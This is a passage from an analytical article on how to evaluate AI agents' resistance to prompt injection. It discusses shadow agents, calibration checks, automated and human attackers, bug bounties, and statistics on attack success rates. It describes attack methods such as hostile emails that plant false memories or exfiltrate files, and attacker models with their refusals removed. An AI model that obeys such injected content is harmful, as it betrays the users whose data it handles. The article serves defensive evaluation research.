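| NanoClaw | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Hermes | GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% |
| Agent built on the Claude Code SDK | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

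The attacks also succeeded 85.7% of the time on unattended OpenClaw and Hermes agents after the researchers replaced the memory files with Mem0, a database that works quite differently from files. These targets weren't easy to attack, since five handwritten attacks never succeeded against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 or against Sonnet 4.6.

Good transfer seems to have required training the attacker model as well as feedback from the shadow agent. The researchers also ran a search that revised each email using that feedback, but without training an attacker model. On a subset of 20 cases, it succeeded 40% of the time against the unattended GPT-5.4 agent and never against Sonnet 4.6.

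The researchers also reran their attacks and the rival ones on the shadow agent to see whether scores on it predicted success on real agents. The correlation for complete success was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is encouraging, but the pool mixed very weak handwritten attacks with very strong trained ones, and telling those apart is easier than ranking attacks of similar quality. The researchers averaged success over all the targets, so the correlation doesn't show how well the scores predict results for any one of them. The shadow agent also ran GPT-5.4 for this check, whereas it had mainly used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in training.

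The stand-in victim did not capture how MiniMax-M2.5, one of the targets, exposed the attack. When this model was answering the user, it stored the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but the complete attack succeeded in only 21.4%, because the model tended to include its reasoning in the visible reply.

There are two other reasons to be careful with the headline rates. The researchers planted 200 false memories directly in OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and kept as test cases only the 108 that changed its behaviour, which favours success on that agent. They also assumed that the email had already reached the inbox. Dana's spam filter might stop some of these messages, and the experiment did not measure how many.

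### DTap's simulated services

The MemGhost team simulated one inbox and one workspace. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate much of the software that agents use. DTap simulates more than 50 environments, including Gmail, Slack and PayPal, across 14 domains. Each environment has its own database and records what the agent has done, and the evaluator can reset it to any earlier state. The simulated tools copy the names, descriptions, inputs and output formats of the official tools, or of a widely used community version where no official one exists.

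This addresses several of the problems above. An agent that sends the payroll file in DTap's Gmail changes the contents of a simulated mailbox, which a program can then check. The developers argue that results transfer to real services because the simulated interfaces closely match the real ones. That is plausible, but they infer it from the design, and a tool can have the right name and output format and still behave differently when something goes wrong.

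Building a platform and benchmark this large and realistic took about 16,000 hours of expert work over 20 months and $120,000 in API credits. The software is open source, so other evaluators don't have to build it again, but they would still have to add their own harness and filters.

In DTap's benchmark, an automated attacker practised for up to ten rounds on a stand-in such as OpenAI's Agents SDK running GPT-5.1. The developers kept a selection of the attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged on other agents, so the success rates are transfer rates. For indirect attacks, they ranged from 17.7% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7% on Google's agent framework with Gemini 3 Pro. The Google agent shares neither a harness nor a model family with that stand-in.

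With GPT-5.2 as the model and only the harness changed, the indirect attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenClaw's design is more secure. It may be, but attacks developed on the Agents SDK could also suit that harness better.

Replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw halved the overall rate, from 35.6% to 17.7%, but the rate rose from 26.1% to 42.4% in the workflow domain, which is probably the closest to Dana's office. Assuming that the newer model was safer for Dana would have been wrong on this set of attacks.

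### When models agree for different reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to look for more in a stand-in model than behavior that usually matches the target's, though choosing by behavior takes little effort. The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families to find out when an open model can help explain a closed one. It is about explanation, and includes no attacks or agents.

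The main test used yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage and measured how much the preference changed, which shows how much the model had relied on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated *r*², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a linear fit to the other's explains.

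The median *r*² was 0.72 for the answers, 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of deleting single words. Random variation can't explain the sentence result, because repeated runs gave an *r*² of at least 0.91. So two models can both answer yes while relying on different parts of the passage.

Some of the agreement on answers arose only because both models were often right. Among questions whose correct answer was "yes", the two medians were much closer, at 0.50 and 0.43. Among only the questions that both models answered correctly, the order reversed. Overall agreement can therefore be a poor guide to whether two models respond alike when the text changes.

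An adaptive attacker depends on those responses. Suppose Dana's assistant and the stand-in both ignore a hostile email, the assistant because it doesn't recognise the sender and the stand-in because the request sounds too urgent. A calmer version might fool only the stand-in. The attacker would then learn to write calmly, which wouldn't help against Dana's assistant because it still wouldn't recognise the sender. This example is an analogy with the question-answering result, so 0.45 is not an estimate of how well attacks transfer.

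Models from the same family didn't always match closely either. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models agreed very closely, but the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including larger Qwens. Chlenski and colleagues advise researchers to test whether a surrogate is valid for the claim they want to make.

### A calibration check

The evaluator can measure this for attacks by running a random sample of them on both the stand-in and the target. The sample should include attacks that failed on the stand-in as well as ones that succeeded. The scenarios, judge and number of runs per attack should be the same on both systems.

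In an invented example, the attacker writes 1,000 emails while practising on a sandbox copy of Dana's assistant, and 200 succeed. The evaluator picks 50 of the successes and 50 of the failures at random and sends them to a test account on the live assistant.

| | Works on the live assistant | Fails on the live assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on the copy | 30 | 20 |
| Failed on the copy | 2 | 48 |

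The two systems agree on 78 of the 100 emails, but that figure depends on the decision to sample equal numbers of successes and failures. To estimate the success rate for the whole pool, the evaluator has to weight each row by its share of the 1,000 emails:

P(*T*) = 0.20 × 30/50 + 0.80 × 2/50 = 0.12 + 0.032 = 0.152.

So about 15% of the emails would work on the live assistant, compared with 20% on the copy. The copy would have missed 0.032/0.152, or about a fifth, of the attacks that work on the live assistant. This fraction is rough because it rests on two emails. The 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 50 is about 1% to 13%, so the copy could be missing from 7% to 47% of the working attacks, even if the figure in the top row is exactly right.

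Isbarov and colleagues ran a similar check on three simulated benchmarks. They compared each benchmark's results with live runs on GitHub for 69 combinations of attack, model and user task, 14 of which succeeded live.

| Simulator | Real successes found | Real successes missed | False alarms | Failures correctly predicted | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 47 | 73.9% |
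| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the highest agreement found none of the working attacks. They scored well because most attacks failed live, and a simulator that always predicts failure will usually be right. An evaluator should therefore report all four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

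The individual errors also showed what was wrong with the simulations. Some attacks read a login credential that GitHub's software leaves in a configuration file. The simulated command line lacked that file and returned nothing, so the attack appeared to fail even when the model had done what the attacker wanted. The false alarms came from attacks that a real sandbox or network restriction would have blocked. These simulators weren't designed for this setting, and the researchers chose most of the attacks because they depended on details of the live system, so the miss rates don't apply to simulation in general.

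One objection to this procedure is that anyone who can run attacks on the target for a calibration check could test the target directly, without a stand-in.

An evaluator with enough access for a full search should run one. But a search needs far more attempts than a check, so an evaluator with enough access for a check may have far too little for a search. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues could make up to 64,000 queries across its 80 scenarios. If Dana's vendor allows 30 messages a day, the 100 emails in the example would take four days, while 64,000 queries would take almost six years.

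The check covers only the attacks in the pool and is valid only until the target changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a way to detect model updates for about 14 cents a year per model, but it requires the model's output probabilities, which aren't available to users of the Claude and GPT-5 families. For those models, the evaluator could occasionally resend a few of the calibration emails to look for changes.

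The evaluator also has to decide which emails to send, because they can send only a few. To prove that Dana's assistant can be broken, they should send the attacks that did best on the copy. If they want to rely on the copy's success rate, they also need to send some that failed on it.

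## Whether the automated attacker represents real attackers

An evaluator can use a calibration check to find out how well a sandbox copy stands in for Dana's assistant. It is harder to check how well the automated attacker stands in for real attackers, because nobody can assign a sample of real criminals to the same scenarios and compare the results. The evaluator has to decide which attackers the automated one should represent, and then look for indirect evidence that it does.

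### Likely attackers and the strongest possible attacker

Dana might want to know how often emails will hijack her assistant next year, which depends on who sends them. Most hostile emails probably come from people who send the same text to thousands of firms and never look at hers in particular. She might also want to know whether anyone could hijack the assistant, including a skilled criminal who has chosen her firm and opened an account with the same vendor to practise.

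These aims call for different attackers.

| Design choice | Imitating likely attackers | Approaching the strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Those seen in real attacks, in realistic proportions | Anything that works, including new techniques |
| Knowledge | What a stranger could find out | The user's task, the defences and the agent's reasoning |
| Tries | Few, since failures may give the attacker away | As many as the evaluator can afford |
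| What the rate estimates | How often an assumed mix of attackers would succeed | A lower bound on what an attacker could achieve |

Most published tests have the second aim. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, and say they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 calls its tests "deliberately permissive". In these tests, the attacker can optimise against the test scenarios and try many times, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with each attempt.

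OpenAI pursues both aims. It gives its automated attacker as much computing power and inside information as it can, and it also looks for real attacks on its products and feeds the techniques it sees into the same system. Using those techniques brings OpenAI closer to imitating real attackers than any of the other projects, but it requires access to real traffic, which outside evaluators don't have.

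An evaluator can't imitate a likely attacker just by weakening a strong one. A small language model and an inexperienced person may both fail often, but there is no reason to expect them to fail at the same things. An estimate for likely attackers also goes out of date quickly, because an attack that only an expert could devise may be on a public website a month later, where other people can copy it.

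### How much the attacker's model matters

Hofer and colleagues ran their tree search with two attacker models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, and kept everything else the same. In the single-task search, the attacker had the user's request in advance. In the universal search, it looked for wording that would work across many tasks.

| Search | Victim | GPT-5 mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker | Ratio |
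|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task | Qwen3-4B | 36.6% | 44.6% | 1.2 |
| Single-task | GPT-5 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 1.6 |
| Universal | Qwen3-4B | 10.7% | 45.2% | 4.2 |
| Universal | GPT-5 | 0.4% | 4.7% | 11.8 |

An evaluator who ran the universal search with GPT-5 mini as the attacker would have reported that Qwen3-4B resists almost nine in ten attacks, but with GPT-5 as the attacker it resists little more than half.

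Hofer and colleagues suggest that universal attacks demand more of the attacker. The smaller model settled on wording that suited individual tasks, while GPT-5 found patterns that worked in many contexts. The universal search is closer to the position of a stranger who emails Dana, and its results depended most on the choice of attacker model.

The exact ratios are uncertain. Each universal figure comes from only four searches, so one unusually good search could raise it considerably, and the 0.4% rests on about eight successes in 1,920 runs. The experiment compared only two attacker models, both from OpenAI, so it doesn't show where the benefit of a better attacker levels off. Real attackers can now use stronger models than GPT-5, so the 4.7% may well understate what they could do to the same victim.

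A small attacker model can still do a lot of damage. He et al. used a 4-billion-parameter model to write attacks on three undefended agents, with around 250 tries on each of 40 AgentDojo task pairs, which each combine one user task with one attacker goal. They compared tree search with a genetic search, which keeps a varied population of attacks and repeatedly rewrites members of it.

| Undefended agent | Tree search | Genetic search |
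|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 50.0% | 92.5% |

The attacker was much smaller than the two agents it broke most often. Its success rates are high partly because He and colleagues chose task pairs on which simple static attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B. But both searches used the same pairs and attacker model, and the genetic search succeeded about twice as often, so the choice of search method deserves as much care as the choice of model.

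A defence can look much stronger against one attacker than against another. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to resist injections. In He and colleagues' experiment, the genetic search hijacked the 8-billion-parameter version on 12.5% of task pairs. Nasr and colleagues used a similar type of search against a 70-billion-parameter version, with up to 800 tries per scenario, and succeeded 96% of the time. The attacker's strength can't explain the whole difference. Even without the defence, the smaller agent was hijacked by only 17.5% of the attacks, and it completed only about 40% of ordinary tasks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. Still, someone who saw only the 12.5% figure might think Meta-SecAlign works well.

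### Attackers that refuse

A capable attacker model is useful only if it will write attacks. When Hofer and colleagues tried to reduce refusals by GPT-5 mini, the share of outcomes in which it refused by leaving the injection empty fell from 37% to 2%, but the share in which it wrote a refusal instead of an attack rose from 10% to 21%.

GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-5 mini, so the comparison between them reflects willingness as well as skill. Hofer and colleagues didn't separate the effects of willingness and skill.

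Refusals by the attacker model make the agent look more secure than it is, because the results count a search that produced no attack as a failed attack. They also make the attacker less realistic, since a criminal whose model refuses can reword the request or switch to another model. Ordinary versions of two Qwen models often declined to write injections, so He and colleagues used versions with the refusal behaviour removed, which anyone can download.

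An evaluator using a safety-trained attacker should read a sample of the failed injections before drawing conclusions about the agent. If a quarter of them aren't attacks, the attacker has had a quarter less practice than the evaluator would assume from the number of tries.

### People and automated search

Human red-teamers are the obvious comparison for an automated attacker, since real attacks come from people, even if those people use AI. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. In each challenge, participants received a user task and an attacker goal from AgentDojo and had to write the injection. The organisers hid the models behind pseudonyms and didn't tell participants whether there was a defence.

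The shortest working attack in each challenge earned $200, and another participant could take the prize by finding a shorter one. The seven highest scorers also shared $14,600. Because longer attacks scored lower, participants had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked.

Twenty-nine scenarios appeared in both the competition and the tests of the automated search. People collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%). This is good evidence that the search missed attacks, but it doesn't show that an individual person is a better attacker. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, and there could be hundreds of participants, while the search ran only once per scenario. If ten people each had an independent 40% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or over 99%. Nasr and colleagues expect that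 the search would also do much better with several independent runs, because its results vary a lot from run to run.

The search compares more closely with individuals, performing in the same range as the only three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of the three broke 75% of the scenarios, about two more than the search, and the other two people broke fewer than the search. However, these people didn't put equal effort into every scenario.

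It isn't clear why people succeeded in the nine scenarios where the search failed. They may have had different ideas, or there may have been more of them. The researchers looked through the search's attacks, without a systematic count, and noticed no completely new strategy. The attacks used familiar methods such as encodings, other languages and false system messages.

The competition also shows why a human success rate is hard to interpret. Each challenge with a defence had a matching one without it, and success rates were often higher with the defence. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attempts succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard only screens text for injections, so adding it shouldn't help an attacker. Probably the two challenges attracted different people, or participants reused attacks from one in the other. If participants' skill and effort can shift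 a rate that much, a small difference between two agents in a human competition may have little to do with the agents.

This competition took place in 2025, and automated attackers have improved since then. PIMiner later successfully attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 far more often than the Gray Swan competition's success rate would suggest. People found attacks in 2025 that one automated search missed, which is still a reason to include human attackers, but it is weak evidence about whether they would outperform automated ones now.

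### Anthropic's live bug bounty

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June 2026. Gray Swan hosted a one-week bug bounty in which expert red-teamers competed for prizes by attacking several companies' models, as it had for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Of the 11 new scenarios, four involved tool use, four involved coding and three involved an agent operating a computer. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and each could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model.

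Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.19% of attempts. The rate was 1.41% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%.

The comparison between companies wasn't entirely even. Anthropic tested its models without the extra protections in its products, while the other companies' models ran in their normal configuration, which may have included similar protections. If it did, Claude's lead is more impressive. Anthropic describes the results as a lower bound on how robust its deployed systems are, but that can hold only for attackers no better than the people who took part that week.

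The same system card reports results from Shade, an automated attacker also from Gray Swan, and from a browser test based on attacks by professional red-teamers. The table gives success rates per attempt for models using extended reasoning, without added safeguards.

| Model | Experts in the bounty, coding | Shade, coding | Red-teamers' attacks, browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.1% | 0.31% | 0.93% |
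| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.41% | 7.03% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 12.71% | 50.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not included | 0.45% | 29.7% |

Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 rank in the same order in all three columns, which supports using such tests to rank models. The size of the gaps between them is much less consistent. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about four times as often as attacks on Sonnet 5 in the bounty's coding scenarios, 23 times as often with Shade, and 34 times as often in the browser. The two models tied across all 11 bounty scenarios combined.

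Mythos 5 looks about as robust as Sonnet 5 against Shade, but the browser attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 roughly 30 times as often as against Sonnet 5. The difference may come from the browser setting as much as from the attackers, since Anthropic didn't run Shade on the browser scenarios. Either way, the Shade coding result would have poorly predicted how Mythos 5 handles hostile web pages without safeguards. With Anthropic's new browser safeguards on, none of these attacks succeeded against either model.

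Shade's higher success rates do not show that it is a better attacker than the experts. Gray Swan had optimised Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, using earlier models, while the experts had a week with new ones. An expert who found a reliable attack could count it only once per scenario and model, but every failed attempt lowered the experts' success rate. The two are also not fully independent, because Shade draws on what human red-teamers have learned.

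The bounty tests a mix of the two aims. Its participants have money at stake, like many real attackers, but they are also experts working on assigned scenarios. This comparison isn't available for every model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, has sections on adaptive attacks in coding, computer use and browsing, but no separate section on a live bounty.

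### The advantage of seeing hidden reasoning

OpenAI argues that its automated attacker has a better chance of staying ahead of real ones because it can read the browser agent's hidden reasoning. The company's longer-term plan also relies on its access to the models' internals, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power.

The argument is convincing about the speed of the search. In Dana's example, the attacker learned from the copy's reasoning that the outside address was the obstacle. A stranger who saw only that no file had arrived might have rewritten the whole email and lost the parts that worked.

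But a faster search doesn't necessarily cover the attacks that outsiders would try. Suppose 100 techniques would work on Dana's assistant. In one month, the vendor's attacker finds 60 of them and the vendor fixes them all. Outsiders, working with less information, find ten. If their ten are a random selection from the 100, the vendor will have fixed about six of them. If outsiders prefer a kind of attack that the vendor's attacker rarely tries, the vendor may have fixed none of the ten, even though its attacker still found six times as many techniques as they did.

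Access to the agent's reasoning might narrow the automated attacker's search. If the agent notes that an address is unfamiliar, the obvious next step is to work on the address. An outsider who can't see the reasoning may try a calendar invitation or a shared document instead. With enough computing power, the automated attacker could explore those routes too.

OpenAI's automated attacker found new strategies, which shows that it adds something to human testing. Its coverage would be better measured by the share of human-found strategies that it had already found by itself. If a bounty turns up 20 working strategies and the attacker had already found 15 of them, it covers 75% of that group's strategies. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give such a figure.

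A vendor could make this comparison whenever outsiders report new attacks. It would need to keep a record of what its attacker had found before each report arrived, and decide in advance what counts as the same strategy. The result would still apply only to reported attacks, and criminals have little reason to report theirs.

OpenAI doesn't claim complete coverage. It expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. The argument about hidden reasoning supports using such an attacker to find weaknesses early, but it gives much less support to the claim that outsiders will fail wherever this attacker failed.

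### When more attacks don't make a safer agent

Developers also use automated attackers to generate successful attacks, then train the agent to resist them. OpenAI trains new versions of its browser agent against its best automated attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. If an attacker covered the range of possible strategies well, training on more of its successful attacks should make the agent more robust against other attacks.

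He and colleagues tested this with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two existing attackers that use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. They ran each attacker on 560 task pairs from AgentDyn, a test environment that extends AgentDojo, and saved every injection that hijacked the agent. They did this separately for agents based on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

PISmith was the more successful attacker. On Qwen3-4B, it broke 68.75% of the task pairs at least once and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. On Llama, the two were much closer, with 1,783 and 1,671 injections.

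He and colleagues then trained agents on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded an agent for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Supervised fine-tuning taught the agent to act on a contaminated task as the original agent had acted on a clean one.

The test used the same 40 AgentDojo task pairs as before and three attacks that hadn't contributed to the training data: a static attack that imitates the formatting of a chat, the tree search and the genetic search. For each agent, the table shows the success rate of the most effective of these attacks, converted to a number of task pairs out of 40. It also includes the results for PIPETTE's own attacker.

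| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The largest difference is in the first row, where the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection fell for an attack on 19 task pairs, compared with 11 for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also gave worse results in two of the other three rows, but only by one or two task pairs, and a slightly better result in the remaining row.

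With 40 task pairs, even the gap between 11 and 19 is weak evidence. If the two agents were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, according to a simple test that treats the results as independent samples. The agent trained on PISmith's attacks completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 54.6% for the RL-Hammer agent, so part of that agent's apparent robustness may come from doing less.

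The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a more successful attacker always provides better training data. PISmith produced two thirds more attacks on Qwen3-4B, and there is no sign that they made the agent safer overall. However, the experiment doesn't show that PISmith's data is worse in general.

### Repeated strategies as an explanation

He and colleagues suggest that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies for drawing the agent away from the user's request, such as claiming that the request is already complete. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for each success. Once the attacker has found a strategy that works, it can earn the same reward by using that strategy on another task, so training gives it little incentive to find a different one. Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse".

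Both attackers have features that should prevent this, but the features respond mainly to wording. RL-Hammer can earn a bonus for injections that share few words with earlier ones or differ from them in a numerical representation of the text. Its developers found that it could earn the bonus by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the start. PISmith encourages less predictable wording, but does so less strongly once attacks begin to succeed.

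If Dana's assistant were trained on 7,000 emails that all make the same false claim in different words, it might become very good at ignoring that claim but learn almost nothing about a fake supplier's notice. A collection of 4,000 emails that use three different strategies could be more useful.

To test their explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategies in each working injection, then reduced the descriptions to 32 common components. Another language model graded how well those components explained unseen attacks, from 0 to 1. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at around 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. For PISmith, the score stopped rising after the first two of nine intervals, and in some cases declined.

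PIPETTE's attacker gets an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy that the components found so far can't explain. The researchers update the components regularly, so a new strategy stops earning the reward once the attacker has used it for a while. PIPETTE's scores on the unseen attacks reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. Training on its attacks also produced the most robust agent in every row of the table.

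This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. PIPETTE's attacks were more varied than its rivals', but there were also more of them (8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama), and the three attackers sampled tasks differently. Nobody has checked the grading model against human judgements. PISmith's score also fell even though each interval only added attacks to its collection, which suggests that the score measures more than coverage. He et al. think that repeated strategies may have crowded out rarer ones when the components were calculated. They acknowledge that they haven't shown low coverage to be the only cause.

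### Why the final test needs a different attacker

If an automated attacker keeps returning to the same few strategies, using it to both train and test the agent gives a misleading result. The agent learns to resist those strategies, so the attacker's success rate falls when it tries them again. The evaluator can't tell from this whether the agent would resist other strategies.

Retraining the attacker on the improved agent is better than replaying its old attacks, because the attacker can respond to what has changed. But the attacker learns from its successes, and He and colleagues suspect that theirs would find too few to learn from against the agent they had just trained. A low success rate in a second round could then mean that the attacker had stopped learning.

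Nasr and colleagues note that training image classifiers on a fixed set of altered images failed to protect them from adaptive attacks. Training gave meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the current classifier, and then only against the type of attack they had used. Similarly, training an agent continuously against one automated attacker may protect it mainly from the kinds of attack that attacker produces.

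The final test should therefore use a held-out attacker, one that played no part in training the agent. Anthropic's browser test uses 129 environments that its models never saw in training. This prevents them from memorising the scenarios, but a model could still do well by recognising a familiar attack strategy in a new environment. An attacker that uses a different search method is a stronger check, and human attackers who haven't worked on the training data are probably stronger still.

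He and colleagues held out both the tasks and the attack methods. When they combined PIPETTE's attacks with their own method of training the agent, the results on the 40 task pairs were good:

| Agent | Best earlier training-based defence, genetic search | PIPETTE, tree search | PIPETTE, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 92.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

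These results are better evidence than a test with PIPETTE's own attacker would have been, but the held-out attackers were fairly weak. Both searches used a 4-billion-parameter model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often. The researchers assume that a real attacker would know how the defence works, yet they gave the searches no instructions specific to PIPETTE. This could matter, because Nasr and colleagues found that an attacker with full knowledge of MELON did better than one without it. AgentDyn and AgentDojo also share some tools and have some similar attacker goals.

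Reuse can also distort results in the opposite direction, when the attacker has trained against the model under test. Gray Swan had trained Shade against several earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic warns that this likely makes attack success rates against Sonnet 4.6 higher and not directly comparable. Some of the drop from 12.71% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.31% for Sonnet 5 could be due to Shade's training against the older model.

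The bounty provides a useful check because its scenarios were new and the participants didn't know which model they faced. The attack success rate in coding fell from 3.3% for Sonnet 4.6 to 0.1% for Sonnet 5, a 33-fold drop, compared with a 41-fold drop for Shade. Sonnet 5 therefore seems much harder to attack in coding, and Shade's earlier practice can't account for most of the difference.

An attacker is no longer held out once the vendor has trained on its attacks. After the vendor of Dana's assistant trains on the attacks from a bounty, for example, those attacks can show only whether the fixes worked. The next test of overall robustness needs people or methods that the vendor hasn't yet trained against.

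## Attempt counts, scoring errors and results of zero

A test with a held-out attacker still produces a list of successes and failures that the evaluator has to turn into a rate. Suppose a new team attacks Dana's assistant in 40 scenarios, with 200 tries in each, and 0.5% of the tries succeed, which is 40 in total. If all 40 successes come from one badly protected scenario, the vendor has a single weakness to fix. If there is one success in each scenario, a patient attacker can eventually succeed in any of them.

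### Three ways to count

Besides success per attempt and success within a budget of *k* attempts, an evaluator can report the share of scenarios broken at least once during the whole test. This share depends on how long the evaluator kept testing.

These measures can rank two models differently. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for models that operate a computer through its graphical interface, with 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 did better per attempt. But Opus 5 did better by scenario, because all five successes against it came in one scenario, while the two against Fable 5.1 came in different ones. Neither ranking means much with so few successes, and Anthropic treats the per-attempt difference as noise.

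If every scenario gets *k* tries and a share *r* of all tries succeed, the share of scenarios broken must lie between *r* and *kr* (or 100%, if *kr* is larger). It is lowest when the successes are concentrated in as few scenarios as possible, and highest when they are spread across as many as possible. In the new team's test, at least one of the 40 scenarios must have broken, so the share could be anything from 2.5% to 100%. With a large attempt budget, readers can infer very little about how many scenarios broke from the success rate per attempt.

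In a post on its defences against prompt injection, Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and the 1.4% is the share of attacks the model encountered that succeeded. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts could be much higher.

Counting only the attacks that the model encountered is sensible in itself. If Dana's assistant never opens the hostile email, the attack fails without testing whether the assistant would resist it.

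### Why the attempt formula fails

If every try had the same chance *p* of success and the tries were independent, all *k* would fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success would then be

P(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Using this formula to turn a published rate for one attempt into a rate for a hundred can give a badly wrong result. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that show how large the error can be.

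| Attempts | Measured | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Two groups of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is only slightly off at 10 attempts, but at 100 it predicts that the attacker will succeed in almost every case, when the attacker actually failed in more than a third of them.

The figures in the last column are calculated as if the attacker had no chance of success in 37% of cases and about a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%. This model closely matches all three measurements, although that doesn't prove it is right. If each attempt had a one in 10,000 chance in the harder 37%, the figures up to 100 attempts would be almost the same, but an attacker who made many thousands of attempts would break most of those cases too.

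If tries at the same scenario are independent and *k* is more than one, differences in difficulty always make the true figure lower than the formula's. Extra tries add little in a scenario that breaks easily, because the attacker has probably succeeded already, or in one that almost never breaks. Mathematically, P(*k*) is a concave function of *p*, so its average over scenarios can't exceed its value at the average *p*.

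The gap was large in Anthropic's July 2026 tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. At that rate the formula predicts 27 broken scenarios, but Shade broke 13. Against Claude Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, and Shade broke 23 scenarios when the formula predicts all 40.

Correlated tries have a similar effect even when every scenario is equally hard. An attacker that settles on a fake supplier notice may send Dana's assistant 50 versions of it. If the assistant has learned to ignore such notices, all 50 will probably fail, and the evaluator will learn little more from them than from the first one alone.

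The formula can instead underestimate the success rate when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in the first round, so taking *p* from that round predicts a 0% success rate for any number of rounds. But the attackers improved in later rounds and won 7.9% of contests within 15 rounds.

It is safer to measure success within *k* attempts directly. For attacks that don't depend on each other, such as a fixed list in random order, one long series of tries is enough. If *c* of *n* tries at a scenario succeeded, the chance that *k* of them picked at random include a success is

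1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The evaluator calculates this for each scenario and then takes the average. The shortcut doesn't work for an adaptive attacker, because its tenth try depends on the first nine. In that case the evaluator has to run several complete searches of *k* tries each.

### Recent rates for Claude models

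The Opus 4.5 figures date from November 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic has since retired an older Gray Swan benchmark on which its models scored at or near the maximum. It now reports results on the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which replays attacks from Gray Swan's competitions. The table shows results from Anthropic's July and September system cards.

| Model | Date of card | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
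|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | September 2026 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
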